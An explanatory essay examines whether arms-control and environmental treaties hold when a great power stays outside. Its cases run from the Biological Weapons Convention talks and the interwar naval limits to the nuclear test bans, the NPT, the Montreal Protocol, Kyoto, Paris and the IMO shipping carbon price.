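The other countries may have been too pessimistic about going ahead without the United States. A smaller group could have trained inspectors, learned what visits reveal and shown American companies that their secrets would be safe. This might have persuaded a later American government to join. But the members would have paid for inspections in countries that few people suspected, and their drug companies would have accepted visits that American competitors avoided. This would not have been worthwhile if it made the members only slightly safer. Unlike clearing its own minefields, opening its laboratories benefits a country mainly if other countries do the same.

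The group could not even agree on a final report, because some delegations wanted the report to blame the United States and others did not. On the last day of a review conference in December, the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the members suspended the conference for a year. The mandate still exists, but the group has not met since.

The United States refused the protocol outright, and Russia and China had objections that could also have stopped it. Britain and France wanted it but did not go ahead without the Americans. Nobody can say whether the danger rose or fell as a result, because the protocol was meant to help answer such questions.

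### The talks since 2022

For the next two decades, the convention's members could hardly discuss verification. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years and again worked by consensus. The members also asked it to design two new bodies, one to advise on science and the other to help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes.

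Members still disagree about verification. At the February 2026 session, some states insisted that every measure be legally binding, while others would accept a mix of binding and voluntary ones, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). A state that accepts only binding measures can hold up verification as effectively as one that opposes it, because it rules out voluntary steps that others could agree to.

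The United States' position remains unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to verify the ban with the help of AI. Yet in August 2026 American delegates questioned references to "legally-binding" measures and were the only ones to object to some wording on money and on how to choose experts. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks. Iranian and Russian ministers had met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely on the convention.

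By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because the remaining sentences dealt with the hardest subjects, including trade sanctions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. None of the agreed text was final, since a state could withdraw its support if the whole package failed. On the first day in August, several delegations had refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in private.

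Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates privately wondered whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. States could use it to improve investigations of alleged attacks, but it does not cover secret production, the problem that Sverdlovsk exposed.

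The working group's last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance. The draft before them would create another working group on verification, open to all members, rather than a way to verify compliance. The verification text that delegates had nearly settled in August was a list of what that group might discuss.

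## Do arms agreements hold with a great power outside?

The delegates in Geneva dropped their inspection protocol in 2001 because most of them thought it would be worth little without the United States. In other cases, governments have gone ahead without a great power. They limited the size of battleships without Japan, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without France or China, and wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without either of those two countries. They loosened the battleship limits within about two years, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century.

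### The naval limits while Japan belonged

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, the other two great powers of the time. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 35,000 tons each and 16-inch guns. It also capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

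Japan accepted 60 percent of the American total partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. An American fleet would then have had to cross the ocean without well-equipped ports on the way. Even so, many Japanese admirals wanted at least 70 percent. One of them, Kanji Kato, swore in 1922 that war with America had begun that day, according to Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

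A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers and smaller ships. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to overrule Kato, who by then headed the naval staff. A gunman shot Hamaguchi soon afterwards, and over the next few years Kato's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

France and Italy refused the 1930 treaty's limits on smaller ships, and the three larger naval powers went ahead without them. Their refusal caused less trouble than one might expect, according to *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an overview of the treaties on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The French and Italians were mainly competing with each other, and neither fleet alone could challenge Britain's. The treaty also allowed its members to build more if an outsider's new ships endangered them.

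### Japan's exit

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for all five, so its limits would lapse at the end of 1936. Japan had wanted all five members to give notice together, but none of the others agreed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that his government had been "constrained to act singly".

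Some of the other powers did not regret the denunciation. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) carried an authoritative French comment that France had never been enthusiastic about the treaty and would not have denounced it, but now that somebody else had, "so much the better". In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis, the American negotiator, told the Senate that every naval power at the next conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the ratios.

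Japan proposed the same upper limit for the three largest navies. Davis objected that equal fleets would make Japan superior. The United States had two coasts to defend and Britain had an empire, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. When the others would not negotiate on the basis of an equal limit, the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936.

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March anyway. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) kept the limit of 35,000 tons per ship, lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches and required members to share details of each new ship at least four months before starting work on it. It did not limit members' total tonnage, so each could build as many battleships as it liked.

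The negotiators had prepared for Japan's absence with two escape clauses. Under the first, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the smaller gun by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the higher limit came back. The second, called the escalator clause, applied if an outsider built or authorised a ship above the limits. Members could then exceed them too, after giving notice and consulting one another for three months.

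Early in 1938, the three governments heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, Time reported. They asked Japan on February 5 whether this was true, and a week later it declined to give the information or to discuss new limits, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). The Japanese navy explained that a country with a weaker fleet could not do without secrecy, according to the Waikato Times' *Navy Strength* (1938). Britain had given much the same reason in 1932 for keeping inspectors away from its depleted stores.

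Britain replied that without an assurance it had to treat the reports as substantially correct. The reported figures were, if anything, too low. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

The members then raised their limits by different amounts, depending largely on how much they feared Japan. The Americans, Japan's main rivals in the Pacific, wanted the biggest ships. Britain did not want to go above 42,500 tons. France said it would stay at 35,000 unless another European power went higher. On June 30 they settled on 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on. According to Hansard, he added that Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day. The British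 treaty record for the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows that Italy joined in December.

A limit on the size of each ship survived Japan's departure, though at a higher level, but the more important limit on how many ships each country could have did not. In May 1938 Congress authorised an American fleet about a fifth larger than the old treaties had allowed.

### Would Germany and Italy have ended the limits anyway?

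Europe's battleship race began before Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In August 1934 the naval writer Archibald Hurd complained in *Bankrupts and Battleships* that Germany, France and Italy had ended the "battleship holiday", the pause in building that followed the treaty. Germany had laid down small battleships of 10,000 tons, he wrote, France had responded with one of 26,500 tons, and Italy had responded to France with one of 35,000 tons.

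Yet as announced, none of these ships broke the limits. France and Italy had laid down no battleships in the 1920s and still had tonnage to use. The peace treaty of 1919 allowed Germany its 10,000-ton ships. In June 1935 Britain went further and agreed that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35 percent of the British fleet's strength. Critics have long blamed this deal for undermining a common front with France and Italy against Hitler, as Best (1981) notes in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*.

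The German agreement made the old ratios much harder for Britain to accept. Those ratios gave Japan 60 percent of Britain's battleship tonnage and Italy 33 percent, and Germany's 35 percent brought the total to 128 percent. A British government that feared a war with all three would sooner or later have wanted more ships. The United States would then have claimed equality with Britain, and Japan a larger fleet to match the American one. The ceilings would probably have come under severe strain by the late 1930s even if Japan had stayed.

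Germany also cheated. *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939* (Hoerber, 2009) lists the *Bismarck* at 41,700 tons and the *Tirpitz* at 42,900. Germany began building both in 1936, when it was supposed to respect the 35,000-ton limit and well before anyone invoked the escalator clause. Italy's new battleships also exceeded the limit. But secret cheating leads honest members to build more only after they discover it, whereas Japan's departure ended the ceilings on a known date. Hitler openly renounced the agreement with Britain only in April 1939, a few months before a war that would have let members suspend the limits anyway.

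Japan's exit therefore determined when the ceilings ended and brought on the race in the Pacific, but the ceilings would probably not have lasted into the 1940s even if Japan had stayed. The United States and Britain could have tried harder to keep them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, their leaders were confident of winning a race with Japan and no longer thought the limits essential to their security. Governments had also come to see shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression, after a decade of seeing it as a waste of money.

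Naval Gazing argues that a treaty can restrain even a country that cheats, because a cruiser that secretly weighs 12,000 tons instead of the permitted 10,000 is much less dangerous than the 20,000-ton ship the country might have built without a treaty. This argument applies to a navy that still pretends to comply, as Germany's did, but not to Japan's, which had stopped pretending by 1937.

### Testing above ground without France and China

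Nuclear explosions in the open air spread radioactive dust around the world, and by the late 1950s scientists were finding it in milk and in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. France carried out its first test in February 1960 and three more over the next 14 months, but the other three countries did not resume testing in that time. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed, citing the French tests as one of its reasons. The United States, which had held off for a year and a half after France's first test, resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

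Talks on a complete test ban stalled over inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries and Britain signed on August 5, 1963, avoided the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal.

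France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty because it was still developing its weapons. China, which had not yet tested any, called the treaty a fraud. If they had signed, both would have had to develop hydrogen bombs through underground testing, which was slower and more expensive. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already finished their biggest tests. The Kennedy administration was so worried about a Chinese bomb that it asked the Soviet government to help stop one. The Soviet government was not interested, but the two governments signed the treaty anyway.

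| | First and last atmospheric tests after the treaty | Number | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 1964 – October 1980 | 22 or 23, depending on the count | About 21 megatons |
| France | July 1966 – September 1974 | 41, plus five safety trials | About 10 megatons |

Together, the French and Chinese tests released about 31 megatons in 16 years (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). American and Soviet atmospheric tests had released about 170 megatons in 1962 alone. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen by roughly 95 percent by the end of the century.

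Each state that stops testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere reduces total fallout, even if others continue. The United States and the Soviet Union, which stopped under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, had caused most of it. The benefit was uneven, since people in French Polynesia and western China lived near tests that continued. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the following year France announced that it would move its tests underground. China stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1980 and promised in 1986 not to start again. Neither France nor China has joined the treaty.

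The arms race continued after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over half of all their nuclear tests after that year. American military leaders had supported the treaty only on condition that the country kept testing underground, kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume tests in the air. Members could also withdraw with three months' notice. All of this made it easier to tolerate tests by China, which had not joined.

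Someone who thinks that every great power must agree could reply that China was not yet a great power, since the government in Taiwan held China's permanent seat on the Security Council until 1971 and signed the treaty. That reply does not apply to France, which had a permanent seat throughout. A stronger reply is that the treaty dealt with fallout, a by-product of the weapons, and did not reduce the danger of nuclear war.

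### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, so France and China qualified whether or not they joined. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

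China and France stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. China denounced the treaty, saying it protected the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. France said it would behave as if it had joined, and from 1975 it took part in meetings where exporting countries worked to agree on rules for selling nuclear equipment.

Their absence mattered less than a superpower's would have, partly because the treaty would have required so little of them. They could have joined and kept their weapons, so their joining would not have made their neighbours feel any safer. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. If China had joined in 1970, India would still have faced a nuclear-armed rival and would probably still have refused to sign.

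The other reason is that most potential nuclear powers did not rely on France or China for protection. West Germany and Japan could give up the bomb because the United States promised to defend them. The Soviet Union could stop its allies in eastern Europe from building one. If the United States had stayed out of the treaty, West Germany would have had to rely on commitments that its own protector refused to make. It would also have been giving up the bomb while its main enemy remained free to hand bombs to East Germany if the Soviet Union had not joined. Each superpower also had a formal veto, because the treaty could not enter into force until both had ratified it.

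The absence of France and China from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did do harm. In the 1970s France sold Iraq a research reactor that Israel later bombed, and agreed to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its order in 1976 and France backed out of the Pakistani deal in 1978. China is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Pakistan might have built a bomb without this help, but it would almost certainly have taken longer.

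In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built a few and gave them up before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since many did not want one or could not afford it, and American protection would have restrained some allies even without the treaty. But inspections let governments check that their neighbours were not building one. South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty even after North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, though both still had American protection.

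The danger from existing nuclear arsenals rose for years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The world's stock of warheads grew from under 40,000 that year to about 70,000 in 1986. Nearly all of them belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union, so two members were responsible for the failure. France and China, which were still outside the treaty, had only a few hundred each.

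### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. President Clinton signed it on September 24, 1996, with the pen that Kennedy had used for the partial ban, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recalls. An annex names 44 states with nuclear reactors that took part in the final negotiations, and all 44 have to ratify before the treaty enters into force. Nine of them are missing:

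| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then withdrew its ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, saying this mirrored the American position. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that by September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty and the Russian authorities were blaming the United States because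 it was still not in force.

The United States is only partly to blame for keeping the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty out of force. If it ratified, Russia would probably restore its ratification and China might well ratify too. But North Korea, India and Pakistan would still have to sign. Egypt, Iran and Israel would still have to ratify, and each watches what the others do. Any one of these states, great power or not, can keep the treaty out of force by refusing, and because several are holding out, no single refusal has been decisive.

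Yet nuclear testing has nearly stopped. States carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, and have carried out about ten since. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the five older nuclear powers resumed testing in response.

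They have kept to this moratorium without a binding ban on underground tests, although a state that has signed a treaty has a general duty not to defeat its purpose. Self-interest explains much of their restraint. The United States has data from more than 1,000 tests and the computers to use it, while China has data from 45. If everyone resumed testing, the countries with the fewest past tests would probably learn the most, which gives the United States a good reason not to resume. It also gives China a reason to resume, but China has not done so openly, perhaps because it expects that the United States and Russia would follow at once.

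The treaty's organisation has also built most of its network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. It cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 it rehearsed such inspections in a field exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

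### Testing and non-proliferation in late 2026

The lack of inspections has begun to matter. In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle it. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing, and already does a great deal of it without nuclear explosions. A few days after the order, Putin told officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

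Trump accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons in secret, which both deny. In August 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, had warned that any new test could set off others and an arms race. The moratorium was still holding in mid-November, when Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, told Kommersant that he was worried about states considering a return to testing.

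The dispute resembles the one over Japanese battleships in 1938. Britain and the United States suspected Japan of building ships above their own limits, and they raised those limits when Japan would not dispel the suspicion. Japan was in fact building the ships, but it is uncertain whether Russia or China has carried out very small nuclear explosions. Inspectors might be able to find out if the treaty were in force. The formal veto did little harm for 29 years, but now makes it harder to settle an accusation that could end the moratorium.

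The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in force and has no end date, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. They hold a review conference about every five years and adopt its final document by consensus. The May 2026 conference in New York was the third in a row to end without a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that each of the three broke down over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops were occupying.

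In an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation in 2026, blamed American and Israeli actions. But the disagreements go well beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute, found members still divided over disarmament, stopping the spread of weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Members are still bound by the treaty when a document is blocked. But countries without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty in exchange for progress on disarmament, and after three failed conferences they have reason to question what they are getting in return.

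### Which absences other states could tolerate

| Agreement | Great powers outside | Did others go ahead? | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 limits on smaller warships | France, Italy | Yes | Yes, until the limits lapsed in 1936 |
| 1936 limits on battleships | Japan, and Italy until 1938 | Yes, with weaker limits that they soon raised | No |
| Partial Test Ban | France, China | Yes | Fallout fell sharply, but the arms race continued |
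| Non-Proliferation Treaty | France and China until 1992 | Yes | Fewer states got the bomb than expected, but arsenals grew until 1986 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | United States and China, and Russia since 2023 | Yes, through a voluntary moratorium | Testing nearly stopped |

The outside power's military strength explains much of why some arms agreements hold and others fail. When Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, it had three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage and could send all of it to one ocean. China had no nuclear weapons when the test ban treaty was signed without it in 1963.

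An outside power's effect on an arms agreement depends on who its rivals are, as well as on its size. The French fleet was large enough to worry Italy, but Britain and the United States did not expect to fight France, so they let France stay out of the limits on smaller ships. In 1938 France saw no need to match Japan's battleships, while the United States, which had the most to fear from them, pressed for the highest limit.

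An outsider that needs decades to catch up also gives the members time to change their minds. By 1980, after 16 years of testing, China had about 200 warheads, while the two superpowers together had more than 50,000. Japan needed only about four years to build the *Yamato*. The Americans could not build a battleship much faster, so they could not safely wait until the *Yamato* was finished. This is why Japan's refusal to answer in 1938 did so much damage.

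The comparison has a serious weakness, because the members risked little by accepting limits in the nuclear cases. They always kept enough weapons to destroy any outsider. In the naval case, they were limiting the very weapons they expected to fight with. The nuclear treaties may have survived without France and China because they required so little of the strongest states, which is also why they reduced the danger of nuclear war less than an agreement to give up the weapons would have.

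Members of an agreement may also stop tolerating a great power's absence as its arsenal grows. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to cap their deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each, without China, which then had about 240 warheads in total. By 2025 China had about 600 and was building faster than any other country. The agreement expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and American officials said the next one would have to include China.

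## Can a resisting great power be brought in or bypassed on ozone and climate?

When a country goes on polluting after others have stopped, its companies may undercut their competitors abroad and its emissions may cancel some of the other countries' cuts, but nobody has to fear an attack. Environmental treaties therefore show the effects of a great power's refusal when there is none of the military fear that ended the naval limits. Every government that resisted the treaty on the ozone layer eventually joined it. The United States, however, has rejected one climate treaty and left another twice. In 2025 it also stopped a plan to charge ships for their emissions, in an organisation where it had no veto.

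### Who resisted the ozone treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift upwards and destroy this ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community did much less, and by the mid-1980s it was the world's largest CFC producer and exported about a third of its output. Britain and France, each home to a large manufacturer, led the resistance to an international limit.

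Each side proposed rules that would have required little change from it. The United States and its allies wanted every country to ban CFC sprays, as they had already done. The European Community proposed a cap on factory capacity, which would have let its underused factories make considerably more CFCs.

European resistance weakened for several reasons. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, and they suspected CFCs. The report caused alarm, although the proof came only after governments had signed the treaty. West Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, broke with Britain and France. In 1986 the American company DuPont, the largest CFC maker, endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. British and French firms now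 risked defending a product that their biggest competitor was preparing to replace. Members of the US Congress also introduced bills to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs.

The American government was divided. In 1987 the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and President Reagan had to overrule the treaty's opponents in the cabinet. If he had sided with them, the United States would have gone from being the treaty's leading supporter to being its main obstacle.

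In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Community won the right to meet its consumption limit jointly, so its members could divide the cuts among themselves. The Soviet Union had unfinished CFC factories in its five-year plan, and negotiators added a clause that let it complete them by 1990 and count their output in its baseline.

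China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol. They used very small amounts of CFCs per person but planned to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. They argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay to repair it. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither government thought this was enough.

The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 without China, because it needed only 11 ratifications from states with two-thirds of the world's consumption. Sears codes the ozone hole as a case of great-power agreement, which describes the eventual outcome well but leaves out the years when others went ahead without China, one of the three great powers on Sears's list. They could not have done so indefinitely, because by the late 1990s China was the world's largest producer of CFCs, and outside the treaty it could have replaced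 much of what other countries gave up.

### What brought China and India in

In London in June 1990, the protocol's members agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries that switched to substitutes. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. The White House at first opposed the fund, fearing that poor countries would demand the same for climate change, and accepted it only with wording that it set no precedent. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since put more than $4 billion into the fund.

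The protocol also limited trade with non-members. Members were barred from importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Later rules covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The threat of these restrictions met both of Barrett's conditions. It was severe because members made and bought most of the world's CFCs, and credible because their own manufacturers benefited when outsiders lost customers. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992.

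The effects of the money and the trade limits are hard to separate because both arrived at about the same time. China and India had made money their main demand, which suggests it mattered most to them. But the trade limits probably reduced how much they could ask for, since a government that expects to lose suppliers and export markets by staying out is in a weaker bargaining position.

Paying a great power also worked after it had joined. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production while its economy was collapsing, and foreign donors paid it to close its remaining factories by the end of 2000. Companies, rather than a government, caused a later problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government, which had been a member for 25 years, inspected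 foam factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 the emissions had dropped sharply.

### How much of the ozone danger remains

The Montreal Protocol is now one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years* reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. These gases last for decades, so the atmosphere responds slowly. According to WMO, their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

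The UN's last complete assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to current policies. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

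A gap in the Montreal Protocol is delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Companies may still make the banned gases as raw material for other chemicals, and Reimann (2026) notes that countries must report this production but need not restrict it. Experts used to assume that about 0.5 percent of it leaked. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* puts the new estimate at 3.6 percent, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

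### The Kyoto Protocol without the United States

Governments tried to repeat this success with greenhouse gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. The American target was 7 percent. Developing countries had no targets. Five months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

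The United States had no formal veto over the Kyoto Protocol, but its rejection gave Russia something close to one. The protocol could take effect only when 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was 36.1 percent, and Australia, which also refused at the time, had 2.1 percent, so the others could reach 61.8 percent at most. They would have had only 44.4 percent without Russia's 17.4 percent, and 53.3 percent without Japan's 8.5 percent. If the United States had joined, neither Russia nor Japan could have blocked the treaty alone.

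Russia used its bargaining position to win concessions on the Kyoto Protocol. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said soon afterwards that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia could meet its target with almost no effort, because the target was the 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then as Soviet industry closed.

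All 36 countries that remained bound by their targets to the end met them, nine of them partly by buying credits abroad. But much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in eastern Europe, which happened before anyone signed the protocol. Production also seems to have moved abroad. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with targets cut emissions at home by about 7 percent but increased the emissions embodied in their imports, leaving their total carbon footprint unchanged. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, and more than half of that increase came from China.

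The American refusal explains only a little of this. If the United States had met its target, it would have emitted just under a billion tonnes less each year, out of roughly 50 billion worldwide. It might also have helped persuade China and India to accept limits later, though the Senate was demanding those limits first. Kyoto's rules were also a problem, because a country that missed its target had to make a larger cut in the next period but could escape this penalty by not accepting another target. Canada withdrew before the first period ended, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second.

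### Paris and the two American withdrawals

Negotiators designed the 2015 Paris Agreement so that President Obama could join without a vote in the US Senate. Each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers found that the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. Delegates changed the word to "should" because "shall" might have counted as a new legal obligation. Even a supportive American government could weaken the treaty, because negotiators knew the Senate would reject a stronger one.

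The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved and which underlies the Paris Agreement. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States was still legally a member in early December 2026, but it had already stopped taking part in most of the work. It sent no high-level representatives to the November 2025 summit in Brazil, for the first time in 30 years, according to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*.

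No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, and most energy investment now supports the agreement's goals. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world would invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, including power grids and nuclear plants, and about half as much in oil, gas and coal. China invests more in clean energy than any other country and installs more than half of the world's new solar panels. The cost of solar power fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, so many governments and companies would now build it without a treaty.

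Fossil fuel emissions have nevertheless risen, from about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2015 to about 38 billion in 2025, though more slowly than in the decade before. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. It estimated that the American withdrawal would add about a tenth of a degree.

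These figures suggest that the others have mostly continued, but far too slowly to meet their goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United States produces about 13 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide and China about a third, so China's coal plants now matter more to the total than American membership does. The American absence probably does more harm to poorer countries. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the UN's main climate fund, and other donors have been slow to fill such gaps. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026 ended without an agreement.

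The United States did not seriously punish countries for staying in the Paris Agreement, but it did threaten to punish them over shipping.

### The plan to charge ships

International shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and falls outside the pledges countries make under the Paris Agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, regulates it instead. In 2023, IMO members agreed that shipping should reach net-zero emissions by or around 2050.

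Their main instrument was to be the Net-Zero Framework, which would have set two limits on greenhouse gases per unit of energy in a ship's fuel and tightened both each year. At first, ships would have paid $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two limits. The proceeds would have rewarded ships that used clean fuels and helped developing countries. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025), the rules were to take effect 16 months after adoption under a "tacit acceptance" procedure, which counts a government's silence as consent.

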